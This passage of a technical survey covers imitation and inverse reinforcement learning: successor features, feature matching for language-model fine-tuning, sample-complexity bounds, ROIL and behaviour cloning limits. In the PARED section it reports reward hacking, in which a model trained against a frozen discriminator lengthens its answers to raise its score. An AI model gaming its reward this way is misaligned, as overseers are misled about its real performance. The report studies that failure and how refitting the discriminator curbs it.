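Optimal transport also fits Ho and Ermon's framework. If the regulariser allows only rewards that differ between any two state-action pairs by at most the distance between those pairs, ψ* is the Wasserstein distance. Some methods train a network to approximate the best such reward. Others compute a plan for moving the learner's visits onto the expert's and give each learner state the negative of its transport cost as a reward. Zhu and colleagues warn that many of these plans ignore the order of states within a run, so they can match the start of one run with the end of another. Their survey compares the methods' designs but not their scores, so it explains why transport should help when overlap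 is small but does not measure how much.

### Successor features

Adversarial training can be unstable because the policy and its reward change together. If we go back to comparing basis values, we don't need a discriminator, because the gaps between the learner's and the expert's basis values give the weights of the reward that best separates the two. We still need a way to estimate a policy's basis values when there are too many states to list.

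Successor features are basis values that start from a particular state and action. For a policy π and feature i,

Fⁱ(s, a) = E[ Rⁱ(s₀, a₀) + γ Rⁱ(s₁, a₁) + γ² Rⁱ(s₂, a₂) + … ], given s₀ = s and a₀ = a

Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation: Fⁱ(s, a) equals the current value of feature i plus γ times the average Fⁱ at the next state and action. For the policy of always staying, the successor feature for "in A" is 10 at (A, stay), 0 at (B, stay) and 9 at (B, go). It is 1 at (A, go) because the agent leaves A and never returns. A neural network can learn these values from recorded transitions by reducing the difference between the two sides of the equation. Averaging Fⁱ over the start distribution and the policy's first action gives the basis value Vⁱ(π).

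Jain and colleagues use this in successor feature matching (SFM), presented at ICLR in 2025. SFM uses the gaps in basis values as the reward weights w. The value of any action is then w₁F¹(s, a) + … + w_kFᵏ(s, a), so SFM can also use the successor features to improve the policy. Abbeel and Ng's projection method uses weights of the same form but solves a whole MDP for each set of weights, whereas SFM takes one gradient step and then recalculates the weights.

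Jain and colleagues estimate the basis values from old transitions, including ones from earlier policies. The flow constraints make this possible. For any function f of the state, if we add up f over a policy's discounted visits and subtract γ times the total of f over the states that follow, everything cancels except the average of f over the starting states. This holds for the visits of any policy, so we can use data from an old policy to estimate the average of the current policy's successor features over the starting states.

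SFM uses features of the state alone, so it can learn from demonstrations that don't record actions, such as motion capture. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, warns that matching state visits does not always ensure similar behaviour. In the two-state example, an agent that moves at every step and one that moves only once can spend the same discounted time in A.

Jain and colleagues tested each method on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration and a million steps of practice per task. SFM's average score, scaled using the scores of a random policy and the expert, was 16% higher than its competitors'. These included behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn, a non-adversarial method, both of which also had the expert's actions. When Jain and colleagues switched to an older reinforcement learning algorithm, SFM did almost as well as before, while the adversarial methods got worse.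 This supports the claim that SFM is easier to train, although Jain and colleagues implemented two of the three adversarial competitors themselves.

Jain and colleagues learn the features during training and hope they are rich enough to express the true reward. Of the six kinds of features they tried, those that help predict the next state worked best. Random features worked well for a four-legged robot but poorly for the other bodies.

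*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the loop between reward and policy. The method fits a diffusion model to the expert's actions to estimate the slope of the log-probability with respect to the action. For a maximum entropy expert with a uniform reference policy, this slope is proportional to the slope of Q(s, a) in the soft Bellman equations. Slopes determine Q only up to a separate constant for each state, the same freedom that leaves V(s) undetermined in a finite MDP. A further stage therefore estimates those constants before the method calculates a reward. Training was two to three times as fast as the fastest rival in most tests, and the rewards were as good or better. The method doesn't need to act in the environment, but it is designed to recover a reward, so someone who wants a policy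 for a new task still has to train one.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each token is added to the end of the text, so the state and action fully determine the next state. The paper's simplest occupancy measure gives every position in a response of T tokens the same weight, 1/T, instead of discounting later positions.

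For a language model, behaviour cloning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each next token in the demonstrations. It has the usual problem that the model trains on prefixes from the demonstrations but has to continue prefixes of its own. Fine-tuning still matches whole responses, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so fine-tuning also minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrated responses to the model's. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would also match the occupancy measure. Other methods can help only because real models fit imperfectly and different distances penalise different mistakes.

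These methods differ in how much of a response they compare at once. *SequenceMatch* (2023) works with prefixes and tokens, and minimises a distance between the model's occupancy measure and the data's. It also adds editing actions that are absent from the data, so the model can backtrack.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) treat the whole answer as one action. They train a second language model, the judge, to estimate the probability that an answer came from a reference set and not from the model being trained. That probability is the model's only reward for a properly formatted answer. The judge's input leaves out the model's reasoning, so the model has to learn on its own which reasoning leads to good answers. They skip the judge's updates when its accuracy is too high, to keep it from separating the reference answers from the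 model's too easily.

Bou and colleagues tested the method on tasks with known correct answers, which they used only for evaluation. On multiplying four-digit numbers, judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters led to the same accuracy as rewarding correct answers directly. On a task that involved writing arithmetic expressions in code, supervised fine-tuning reached about 45%. A judge with 32 billion parameters led to better results than rewarding correct answers, but only after 4,000 training steps, and the direct method had a shorter training run. They also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals. Scientists found these harder to tell from real abstracts than those written by leading general-purpose models. This is good evidence of imitation, but it doesn't show that the proposed research would be good.

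### Matching a model's own representations

Comparing features of responses brings us back to basis values. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, take their features from a frozen copy of the model they are training. They run each response through the copy and record the activations at the last token, a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through its layers. If φ(y) is the resulting list of numbers for a response y, the loss for a prompt is

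‖ average of φ over the model's responses − average of φ over reference responses ‖²

The method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), is designed to make this mismatch small for each prompt separately. This is stricter than matching averages over all prompts, where an error on one prompt could cancel an error on another.

The data usually contains only one reference response, y_ref, for each prompt. Using its features in place of the reference average raises the expected loss by a constant, which doesn't affect training. Jelassi and colleagues then sample n responses from the model and give response yⱼ the reward

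rⱼ = 2 φ(yⱼ) · [ φ(y_ref) − average of φ over the other n − 1 responses ]

As in SFM, the weights are the expert's features minus the learner's. Subtracting the learner's features discourages a response from resembling the model's other responses, which preserves variety. In practice, the method also rescales the features so that a few large or correlated ones don't dominate, and adds some ordinary next-token training.

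The table shows results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100,000 programming questions with answers. One accuracy column gives the share of test problems the model solves with its single most predictable answer, and the other gives the share it solves within 16 attempts. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts held-out text.

| Training | One answer | 16 attempts | Cross-entropy | Feature-matching loss |
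|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reward for passing tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Jelassi and colleagues found that EBFT did about as well as training on test results, without using the tests. Rewarding passed tests made the model much worse at predicting text. Even without the added next-token training, EBFT predicted held-out text better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains for exactly that. They suggest that with rescaled features, the loss approximates a divergence that is close to KL when the model is close to the data. During training, the model wrote only eight tokens at a time, but the feature-matching loss also fell for much longer responses.

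It is less clear that closer matching caused the better answers. After training on raw code with no questions or tests, models trained with EBFT solved 52.4% of problems on a single random attempt, compared with 46.7% for supervised fine-tuning. But the two methods had almost the same feature-matching loss (0.320 and 0.321), and their cross-entropy differed by no more than 0.002. Replacing the frozen copy's weights with random ones worsened results only modestly. Some of the benefit may come from training on the model's own text, regardless of which features supply the reward. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters. Each update takes longer than in supervised fine-tuning because the model has to generate responses.

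### Eight features with names

Activations are hard to interpret, so it is hard to tell what EBFT's reward favours. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses eight features instead. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five describe the mix of topics in the response, and one is the response's length. The paper's method, PARED, fits a logistic discriminator to these features, their squares and the products of every pair, which makes 44 quantities. The reward is log D, where D is the discriminator's output, and a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.

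The discriminator provably can do no better than chance exactly when the demonstrations and the model's responses have the same average for each of these quantities. PARED is therefore close to classical feature matching, with 44 features instead of eight. The squares and products let PARED compare how much the features vary and how they occur together.

Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from another AI model, GPT-5.1, which answered the same questions for adults and for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, and a single model with 3 billion parameters learned to answer both audiences. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and Wiliński and colleagues excluded cases where its choice changed with the order. The table gives the share of the remaining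 comparisons that the trained model won.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for the two scores | 73.8% | – |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED improved a model already fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, so fine-tuning had not captured everything useful in them. DPO, which trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to saved responses of its own, did almost as well, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. Rewarding the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores made the fine-tuned model worse, so the demonstrations supplied useful information about how to weigh the features. With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than fine-tuning, and combining the two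 methods added little.

PARED's advantage over rewarding the two scores did not hold in every setting. Without fine-tuning, rewarding the scores did as well as PARED (72.4% against 72.1%). With Gemma, a model from another family, fine-tuning followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons, compared with 75.9% for fine-tuning followed by rewarding the scores.

Because the features have names, Wiliński and colleagues could see how a model exploited the reward. In one test, they fitted the discriminator once and froze it. It had learned to treat length as a sign of an expert answer, and the model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator almost always scored the model's answers above the demonstrations. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

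When the discriminator was refitted to recent responses during training, as is normal in PARED, the average length stayed near 648 tokens. The experiment was also repeated without the length feature.

| Features and starting point | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| With length, after fine-tuning | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| With length, no fine-tuning | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Without length, after fine-tuning | 83.7% | 84.6% |
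| Without length, no fine-tuning | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Refitting made little difference unless length was one of the features, in which case it made a large one. Leaving out length also raised the result without fine-tuning from 72.1% to 84.6%, which is higher than supervised fine-tuning alone. PARED therefore seemed to need a fine-tuned starting point largely because length was included. The same language model judged every comparison, so its biases about style or length may account for part of these differences.

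Wiliński and colleagues also measured the distance between the full distributions of the eight features in the model's responses and in the demonstrations. Without fine-tuning, PARED reduced this distance by about 69%, but the distance increased in the runs with the best win rate, which started from a fine-tuned model. By the end of the refitted run in the length test, the discriminator could barely distinguish the model's responses from the demonstrations. These findings are compatible because the discriminator compares only 44 averages, which can stay close while the distributions move apart.

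## How many demonstrations are needed, and when is it better to copy actions?

Many of the tests described so far gave the algorithm the expert's exact basis values. A designer who has only recordings of the expert must estimate them. The number of recordings needed for a good estimate partly determines whether matching these values is worth the extra effort over copying the expert's actions.

### Averaging over trajectories

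A trajectory is the recording of one run. To estimate the i-th basis value from m trajectories, we add up the feature along each one, with the usual discounting, and average the totals:

estimate of Vⁱ(π_E) = (1/m) Σⱼ Σₜ γᵗ Rⁱ(sₜ, aₜ)

where j runs over the trajectories and t over the steps in each. The true basis value covers an endless run, but recordings stop. If the features lie between 0 and 1, the steps from H onwards can add at most γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ). Abbeel and Ng therefore choose H so that γᴴ = ε(1 − γ), which limits the missing part to ε. For an error of 0.1, this takes 44 steps with γ = 0.9 and 688 steps with γ = 0.99.

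Shorter recordings can distort the comparison. With γ = 0.99, the first 50 steps carry 39% of the total weight, so a 50-step recording of an expert who never leaves a region would show about 39 discounted steps there instead of 100. Boularias and Chaib-Draa point out in *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* that the expert's and learner's basis values are then not comparable, because the learner's come from the flow constraints and cover an infinite run. Dividing the expert's estimate by 0.39 would correct this only if the expert's later behaviour resembled the first 50 steps.

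### A bound that ignores the number of states

Abbeel and Ng's bound on m uses Hoeffding's inequality. If we average m independent numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that the average differs from the true mean by more than τ is at most 2 exp(−2τ²m). Basis values multiplied by 1 − γ lie between 0 and 1, so the inequality applies to each. The chance that at least one of the k estimates is off by more than τ is then at most 2k exp(−2τ²m).

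Abbeel and Ng divide the permitted loss ε into two halves, one for errors in the estimates and one for the algorithm's imperfect match. The Euclidean length of the k errors is at most ε/2 if each error is at most ε/(2√k). After multiplying by 1 − γ, this means τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Substituting this τ and requiring the chance of failure to be at most δ gives

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With this many trajectories, the learner's value is within ε of the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of trajectories needed does not depend directly on the number of states, because we estimate only k averages. If every state has its own feature, however, k equals the number of states.

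The driving experiment used 15 features. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3,000 × 6.4, or about 19,000 trajectories. No policy can be worth more than 10 here, so an allowed error of 1, a tenth of the maximum, is not an especially strict requirement. Halving the allowed error would take four times as many trajectories.

Abbeel and Ng actually learned each driving style from a single two-minute drive. Part of the difference is that Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which each run's total is either 0 or the maximum with equal probability. A driver with a steady style varies much less, and if the totals vary by a tenth as much, roughly a hundredth as many trajectories are enough. Repeating the derivation with Brown and Niekum's tighter measure, the largest gap, removes the factor of k outside the logarithm but still requires about 1,300 trajectories. The driving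 test had no true reward, so we don't know how much value the learners lost by having only one demonstration.

### Matching and copying on a grid

Abbeel and Ng measured the loss on their 128 by 128 grid, where they knew the reward. They varied the number of expert trajectories from 1 to 100,000 and averaged over 20 grids. One version of their algorithm used all 64 regions as features, and another used only the regions with a reward, but not the sizes of those rewards.

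They compared these with three ways of copying the expert's actions. The simplest repeated the expert's action in any cell that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. The other two applied one rule throughout each region. One chose each action as often as the expert did there, and the other always chose the expert's most common action there.

Matching came close to the expert's value with only a few trajectories, far fewer than the copying methods needed, and it needed even fewer when it was given the relevant regions. Copying with one rule per region did better than copying cell by cell when there were few trajectories, but it never reached the expert's value, because a good policy takes different actions in different parts of a region.

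The test favoured matching in some ways. The planner had the transition probabilities. The algorithm returned a set of policies and was scored on the value of the best one, which a designer can't identify without the reward. The cell-by-cell copier learned about each cell only from demonstrations in that cell, whereas most supervised learning methods would also learn from neighbouring cells.

Boularias and Chaib-Draa tested a copying method that does use neighbours. In a state without a demonstration, it takes a majority vote among the nearest states that have one. They gave each method ten trajectories of 50 steps on smaller grids, where moves succeeded 90% of the time. They also tested LPAL and maximum margin planning (MMP), which looks for a reward under which the expert outperforms every other policy, by a margin that increases with how much that policy's actions differ from the expert's.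 The table shows results for a 16 by 16 grid with 64 features.

| Method | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Expert | 0.528 |
| Copying the nearest demonstrated states | 0.520 |
| MMP, estimated basis values | 0.000 |
| LPAL, estimated basis values | 0.026 |
| MMP, calculated basis values | 0.525 |
| LPAL, calculated basis values | 0.435 |

Averaging over trajectories ignores the transition probabilities, even when the designer knows them. The last two rows use Boularias and Chaib-Draa's remedy, which is to consider all the policies that agree with the expert in every demonstrated state and calculate those policies' basis values from the flow constraints. MMP then compares the learner with whichever of these policies is best under the current weights. LPAL compares the learner's basis value for each feature with the highest value that any of these policies achieves.

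The remedy needs useful features. On a 24 by 24 grid with a separate feature for each cell, MMP with calculated basis values earned only 0.05 per step, while the copier earned 0.28 and the expert 0.31. The demonstrations gave no information about rewards in cells the expert hadn't visited.

Copying from neighbours worked on the grids because nearby cells usually have the same best action. It did poorly on two simulated racetracks, where a slight difference in position or speed can change the best action. MMP with estimated basis values failed on the track with random starts but did well on the one where every run started in the same place, because there the demonstrations covered most of the states a car could reach.

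### Demonstrations that don't show how often

All these estimates assume that the recordings show each state about as often as the expert would visit it. This assumption can fail if a driving instructor demonstrates only difficult junctions, or if a designer asks the expert for the right action in a list of unconnected situations. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that matching can then fail to recover the expert's policy, even when the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the recordings include a demonstration for every state.

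The example has two states, A and B. In A, the agent can try to stay or leave for B, but an attempt to stay has a small probability of sending it to B. Once in B, the agent remains there. The expert always tries to stay in A. The data consist of one demonstration in each state, so they show the expert's whole policy.

Suppose every run starts in A, staying fails 1% of the time, and γ = 0.9. The expert makes 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.17, discounted visits to A. But half the data come from B, so the estimate is 5 visits to each state. With one feature for each state-action pair, Doko and colleagues' version of LPAL chooses a policy to minimise the largest absolute gap from this estimate. GAIL, without its entropy term, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead.

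| Occupancy measure | (A, stay) | (A, leave) | (B, stay) | Probability of staying in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 9.17 | 0 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Estimate from the data | 5 | 0 | 5 | – |
| Best by largest gap | 5 | 0.45 | 4.55 | 92% |
| Best by Jensen–Shannon | 5.17 | 0.44 | 4.40 | 92% |

(These figures solve the flow constraints for the MDP in the paper's diagram. The occupancies printed with the diagram do not satisfy those constraints.)

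Both methods produce a policy that leaves A on 8% of visits, which the expert never does, because this is the only way to reach B often enough. If the reward is 1 for each step in A, the expert earns 9.17 and the learners earn about 5.5. A thousand more demonstrations in each state would leave the estimate at 5 and 5. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because it only repeats the demonstrated actions.

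Doko and colleagues drop LPAL's requirement that the weights be non-negative, so their version measures absolute gaps. This change doesn't explain the failure, because the original LPAL, which maximises the smallest advantage over the estimate, would stay in A with probability 0.91.

The paper's own method, ROIL (Robust Offline Imitation Learning), considers every policy that takes the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state, since any of them might be the expert's, and does not estimate the expert's visits. For each feature, it finds the lowest and highest basis values these policies can reach. It then picks the policy among them that minimises the largest distance from any of its basis values to either end of that feature's range. This minimises the worst-case loss over all the possible experts and all rewards whose absolute weights add up to at most 1. Finding the ranges takes two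 planning problems per feature, and a single linear program then finds the policy. If every state has a demonstration, only the expert's policy remains, so ROIL returns it.

### When frequencies carry information

Ignoring how often states appear in the data can also be a mistake. In another of Doko and colleagues' examples, the agent's only real choice comes at the first step. One action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a bad state with a reward of −1 per step. The agent then stays in that state for the rest of the run. The single feature equals the reward. The expert goes to the good state, but the data includes only steps recorded after it arrives.

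With γ = 0.9, the expert's basis value is 9. A policy that goes to the bad state has a basis value of −9 and is also consistent with the demonstrations. ROIL therefore targets the midpoint, 0, by picking each action half the time. Matching does better because the expert is always in the good state in the data. Rescaled to cover ten discounted steps, the estimate is 10, and the closest a policy can come is 9, by going to the good state. Behaviour cloning has no demonstration of the first step to copy.

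A designer who trusts the frequencies can add them to ROIL by keeping only the possible experts whose basis values are within some tolerance of the estimates. The loss is then at most the largest estimation error plus the tolerance, which is similar to LPAL's guarantee. Another version, ROIL-P, assumes the expert is nearly optimal. It samples random rewards and keeps the 10% under which the demonstrations look best.

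Doko and colleagues compared the methods on a 40 by 40 grid, where each cell's colour determined its reward, with up to 10,000 demonstrated steps. LPAL did very well when the data came from the expert's own runs. In a second test, an agent moving at random chose the states and the expert supplied the action for each. LPAL and GAIL did badly there, and more data did not necessarily help, because the data had the random agent's visit frequencies. ROIL worked well in both tests, though it was conservative when data were scarce, and ROIL-P was much less so. Every method that planned used the true transition probabilities.

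### How fast copying improves

In the first section's toy example, a learner that agreed with the expert 99% of the time could still spend half its time on the verge. More demonstrations reduce this risk. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) considers N demonstrations of H steps each, in an MDP with |S| states and undiscounted rewards. If the expert is deterministic, the return from behaviour cloning falls short of the expert's by at most about |S|H²/N on average. One factor of H arises because a longer run gives the learner more chances to meet a state missing from the data, and the other because a mistake can ruin all the remaining steps.

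When the transitions are unknown, no method has a better worst case than copying the expert's actions, even if the learner can act in the environment and ask the expert what to do in each state it meets. In a state it has never seen, the learner knows neither the expert's action nor where each action leads.

Knowing the transitions does help. Rajaraman and colleagues' method MIMIC-MD copies the expert in states that appear in the data, and chooses actions in the other states so that its visits match the expert's estimated visits. Its loss is at most about |S|H^{3/2}/N, which is smaller than cloning's bound by a factor of √H, or 10 for runs of 100 steps. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, prove that the exponent of 3/2 on H can't be reduced when there are at least three states.

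In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) are more optimistic about copying. They analyse cloning with the log loss, which is −log of the probability the learner gave to each of the expert's actions. Summed over a run, this loss depends on the probability of reproducing all the expert's actions in that run. A learner that errs on 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of reproducing 100 steps in a row, so each recorded run strongly favours a policy that makes no errors.

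Suppose the expert is deterministic and its policy belongs to a finite set Π. With n demonstrations, the loss is at most of order R log|Π|/n, where R is the largest total reward a run can earn. If R is fixed, this bound does not depend on the run's length H. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H². But it does grow in proportion to H² if the expert may also follow an unrelated rule at each step, because log|Π| then grows with H too. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the reward rescaled to remove the effect of length, longer runs did not increase the loss.

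This guarantee depends on Π containing the expert. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) shows that extra data can bring little benefit in practice. In the tabletop game Klask, players steer pegs to knock a ball into a goal. A cloned policy trained on 80,000 steps of human play followed the ball, but after a collision it drifted to the wall and stayed there. With synthetic demonstrations, increasing the data from 80,000 to 5 million steps made the policy imitate the expert visibly better, but its average goal difference remained about 0.015 per episode below the expert's. The network had two layers of 64 units, so it may have been too small to represent the expert.

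### Complicated experts

An expert's policy can be complicated even when the environment is simple. People are inconsistent and react to things the state leaves out, so a set of candidate policies that contains theirs may have to be very large. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) gives an algorithm, SPOIL, that makes no assumption about the expert. It assumes instead that, for every policy π, the value of taking an action and then following π is a weighted sum of d known features.

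SPOIL relies on an identity for how much the expert outperforms the learner. At each state the expert visits, we take the learner's value for the expert's action and subtract its average value for the actions the learner would choose there. The discounted sum of these differences is the gap between expert and learner. Because the sum covers only the expert's visits, the learner can estimate it without acting in the environment.

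In each round, a critic picks the action values that make the expert look best relative to the learner, and the learner shifts probability towards actions with higher values. The critic's weights are proportional to the average difference in features between the expert's actions and the learner's, in the states the expert visited. SPOIL therefore compares actions, as cloning does, but ignores differences between them that don't change the features.

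The number of expert samples in SPOIL's guarantee grows as d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), however complicated the expert is. Abbeel and Ng's bound has only (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so SPOIL's has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. However, SPOIL doesn't need the transition probabilities.

Moulin and colleagues tested this in a random MDP with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features. They used a simple expert with seven parameters and a complicated one, a three-layer neural network trained to behave like the simple expert. SPOIL did well with both. Cloning did much worse with the neural network, even though the expert was among the candidate policies it searched. Since the two experts were trained to behave alike, the main difficulty seems to have been the size of the set of candidates. Moulin and colleagues note that the opposite case, a simple expert in a complicated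 environment, is also common, and they expect cloning to do better there.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument relies on the learner reproducing the expert's actions exactly. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learner will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die out by themselves.

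The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that imitates closely therefore destabilises one of the systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, a policy that did nothing ended up with smaller errors than every learned policy.

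The result covers any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy whose randomness, if it has any, is the same in every state. That includes inverse reinforcement learning when the learner can't practise. The result need not hold for more complicated policies. In the simulation, errors grew more slowly for diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, and more slowly still when these policies committed to several actions at a time. Ordinary cloning also works if the expert keeps the system stable and its demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states. But if the system may be unstable by itself, no method that uses only demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in errors in the worst case.

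### When each method has the advantage

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare cloning with matching by a learner that can practise in the environment. The number of demonstrations needed grows with log|𝓡| for matching and with log|Π| for cloning, where 𝓡 is the set of possible rewards and Π is the set of possible policies. Matching therefore has the advantage when a few features describe the reward but the expert's policy is complicated. If only one reward is possible, the matching learner needs no demonstrations.

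Cloning needs fewer demonstrations than matching when the expert is simple and deterministic but the environment is very random. To reach an error of ε, cloning needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε, while matching needs a number proportional to 1/ε². In the example with states A and B, one step in each state is enough to learn what the expert does. But the expert's discounted visits to A depend on when staying first fails, and estimating their average to within 0.2 with 95% confidence takes about 330 runs. If neither the expert nor the environment is random, both methods need a number proportional to 1/ε.

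Li and colleagues also tested their own matching method, MB-AIL, which learns a model of the transitions during training. They gave every method 64 expert trajectories for each of three simulated robots. OPT-AIL is an earlier matching method with theoretical guarantees.

| Robot | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
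| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

Every matching method beat cloning on every robot, but the results are averages over only three training runs. The matching methods also differed from one another on the humanoid, which shows that much depends on how well the learner uses its practice.

When demonstrations don't include actions, as in a video of a car that doesn't show the driver's hands, the learner has no actions to copy. Moulin and colleagues' paper on optimistic exploration studies learners that see only the reward features of each expert step. It proves that such a learner must practise, however many demonstrations it has, because it can't otherwise find out which actions lead to the states the expert prefers. The learner also needs a number of expert samples proportional to 1/ε², even with unlimited practice and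 a deterministic expert. For instance, if the expert spends just over half its time in the better of two states, the learner needs many samples to recognise that small preference.

If the demonstrations were chosen to teach or given as answers to questions, rather than sampled from the expert's normal runs, their frequencies are misleading, and copying or ROIL is safer than matching. Copying still needs demonstrations for the states the learner will meet, which is harder to ensure in a competitive game because an opponent can steer play into positions the experts never reached. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* that good features can make up for some missing positions, and that a learner that can question the experts during play doesn't need this coverage in advance.

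A designer who knows the transition probabilities can combine the two approaches, as MIMIC-MD does. In the example with A and B, copying the expert's action and solving the flow constraints gives exactly 9.17 visits to A, without averaging over runs. A designer who has only recordings, with no simulator or opportunity to practise, has to use cloning or a method like SPOIL. Cloning is better if the expert's rule is simple, and SPOIL is better if a short list of features describes the value of every action.

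## How can two policies with matching values still differ?

Equal basis values guarantee equal expected reward only when the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. Even then, the guarantee applies to the average over many runs and assumes that nobody else in the environment reacts to the learner's actions.

### When a feature is missing

Suppose the best weighted sum of the features differs from the true reward by at most e at each step:

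R(s, a) = w₁R¹(s, a) + … + w_kR^k(s, a) + u(s, a), with |u(s, a)| ≤ e

The function u is the part of the reward that the features leave out. We multiply by the occupancies as before and subtract the expert's value from the learner's:

V(π) − V(π_E) = w₁d₁ + … + w_kd_k + Σ u(s, a) [x(s, a) − x_E(s, a)]

If the learner matches every basis value, each gap dᵢ is 0 and only the last sum remains. It can't exceed e times the sum of |x(s, a) − x_E(s, a)|. Each occupancy measure adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so the absolute differences add up to at most twice that, which happens when the two policies have no state-action pairs in common. Therefore

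|V(π) − V(π_E)| ≤ 2e/(1 − γ)

In the two-state example, two agents have the same basis values for being in A and being in B, although one moves at every step and the other moves only once. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1 for each "go", their values differ by about 0.95.

These features give staying and going the same reward within a state. The closest weighted sum gives every step a reward of −0.05, which is 0.05 too low for staying and 0.05 too high for going. So e is 0.05 and the bound is 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1. The actual difference is slightly smaller because both agents sometimes go from A.

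Syed and Schapire include the same term, 2e/(1 − γ), in their guarantee for MWAL, where it uses up part of the permitted loss. With γ = 0.99 and a permitted loss of 1, out of a maximum value of 100, the guarantee applies only if e is below 0.005. Extra demonstrations don't reduce e. A designer who suspects that a feature is missing can compare its basis value under the two policies, but this only works for features that someone thinks to check.

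### Equal averages, different risks

A learner that matches the expert's whole occupancy measure avoids this problem, because x − x_E is then 0 everywhere and the sum is 0 for any u. But occupancies, like values, are averages over runs.

Suppose the reward in the two-state example is 1 for each step in A and 0 for each step in B. The return of a run is its discounted total reward, so a run that never leaves A has a return of 10 and a run that leaves at once has a return of 1. A policy that flips a fair coin at the start to choose between these runs has an average return of 5.5. The stationary policy with the same occupancies stays in A with probability 10/11 at each step and never leaves B, and its average return is also 5.5.

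Every run of the coin-flip policy has a return 4.5 above or below the average, so the standard deviation is 4.5. Under the stationary policy, the number of steps N spent in A varies from run to run, and the return is 10 × (1 − 0.9ᴺ). The standard deviation of these returns is only about 2.8.

| Return | Coin flip at the start | Stationary equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 | 2.8 |
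| Chance of less than 2 | 50% | 17% |
| Chance of more than 9 | 50% | 14% |
| Average of the worst tenth of runs | 1 | 1.1 |
| Average of the worst half of runs | 1 | 3.1 |

These policies have the same occupancy measure, but an investor who couldn't afford a return below 2 would care which one managed the money.

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes earlier methods that match both the average return and the average over one chosen fraction of the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. Matching one fraction may not be enough, because the two policies in the table are almost equal on the worst tenth of runs but far apart on the worst half.

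Lazzati and Metelli instead match the whole distribution of returns. They mostly assume that the learner knows the reward and must learn the expert's attitude to risk. They measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average amount by which returns would have to shift to make the distributions match. They prove that a stricter measure, total variation, can require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the run. Total variation ignores how close two returns are, so it treats 5.00 and 5.01 as simply different.

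### What the learner has to remember

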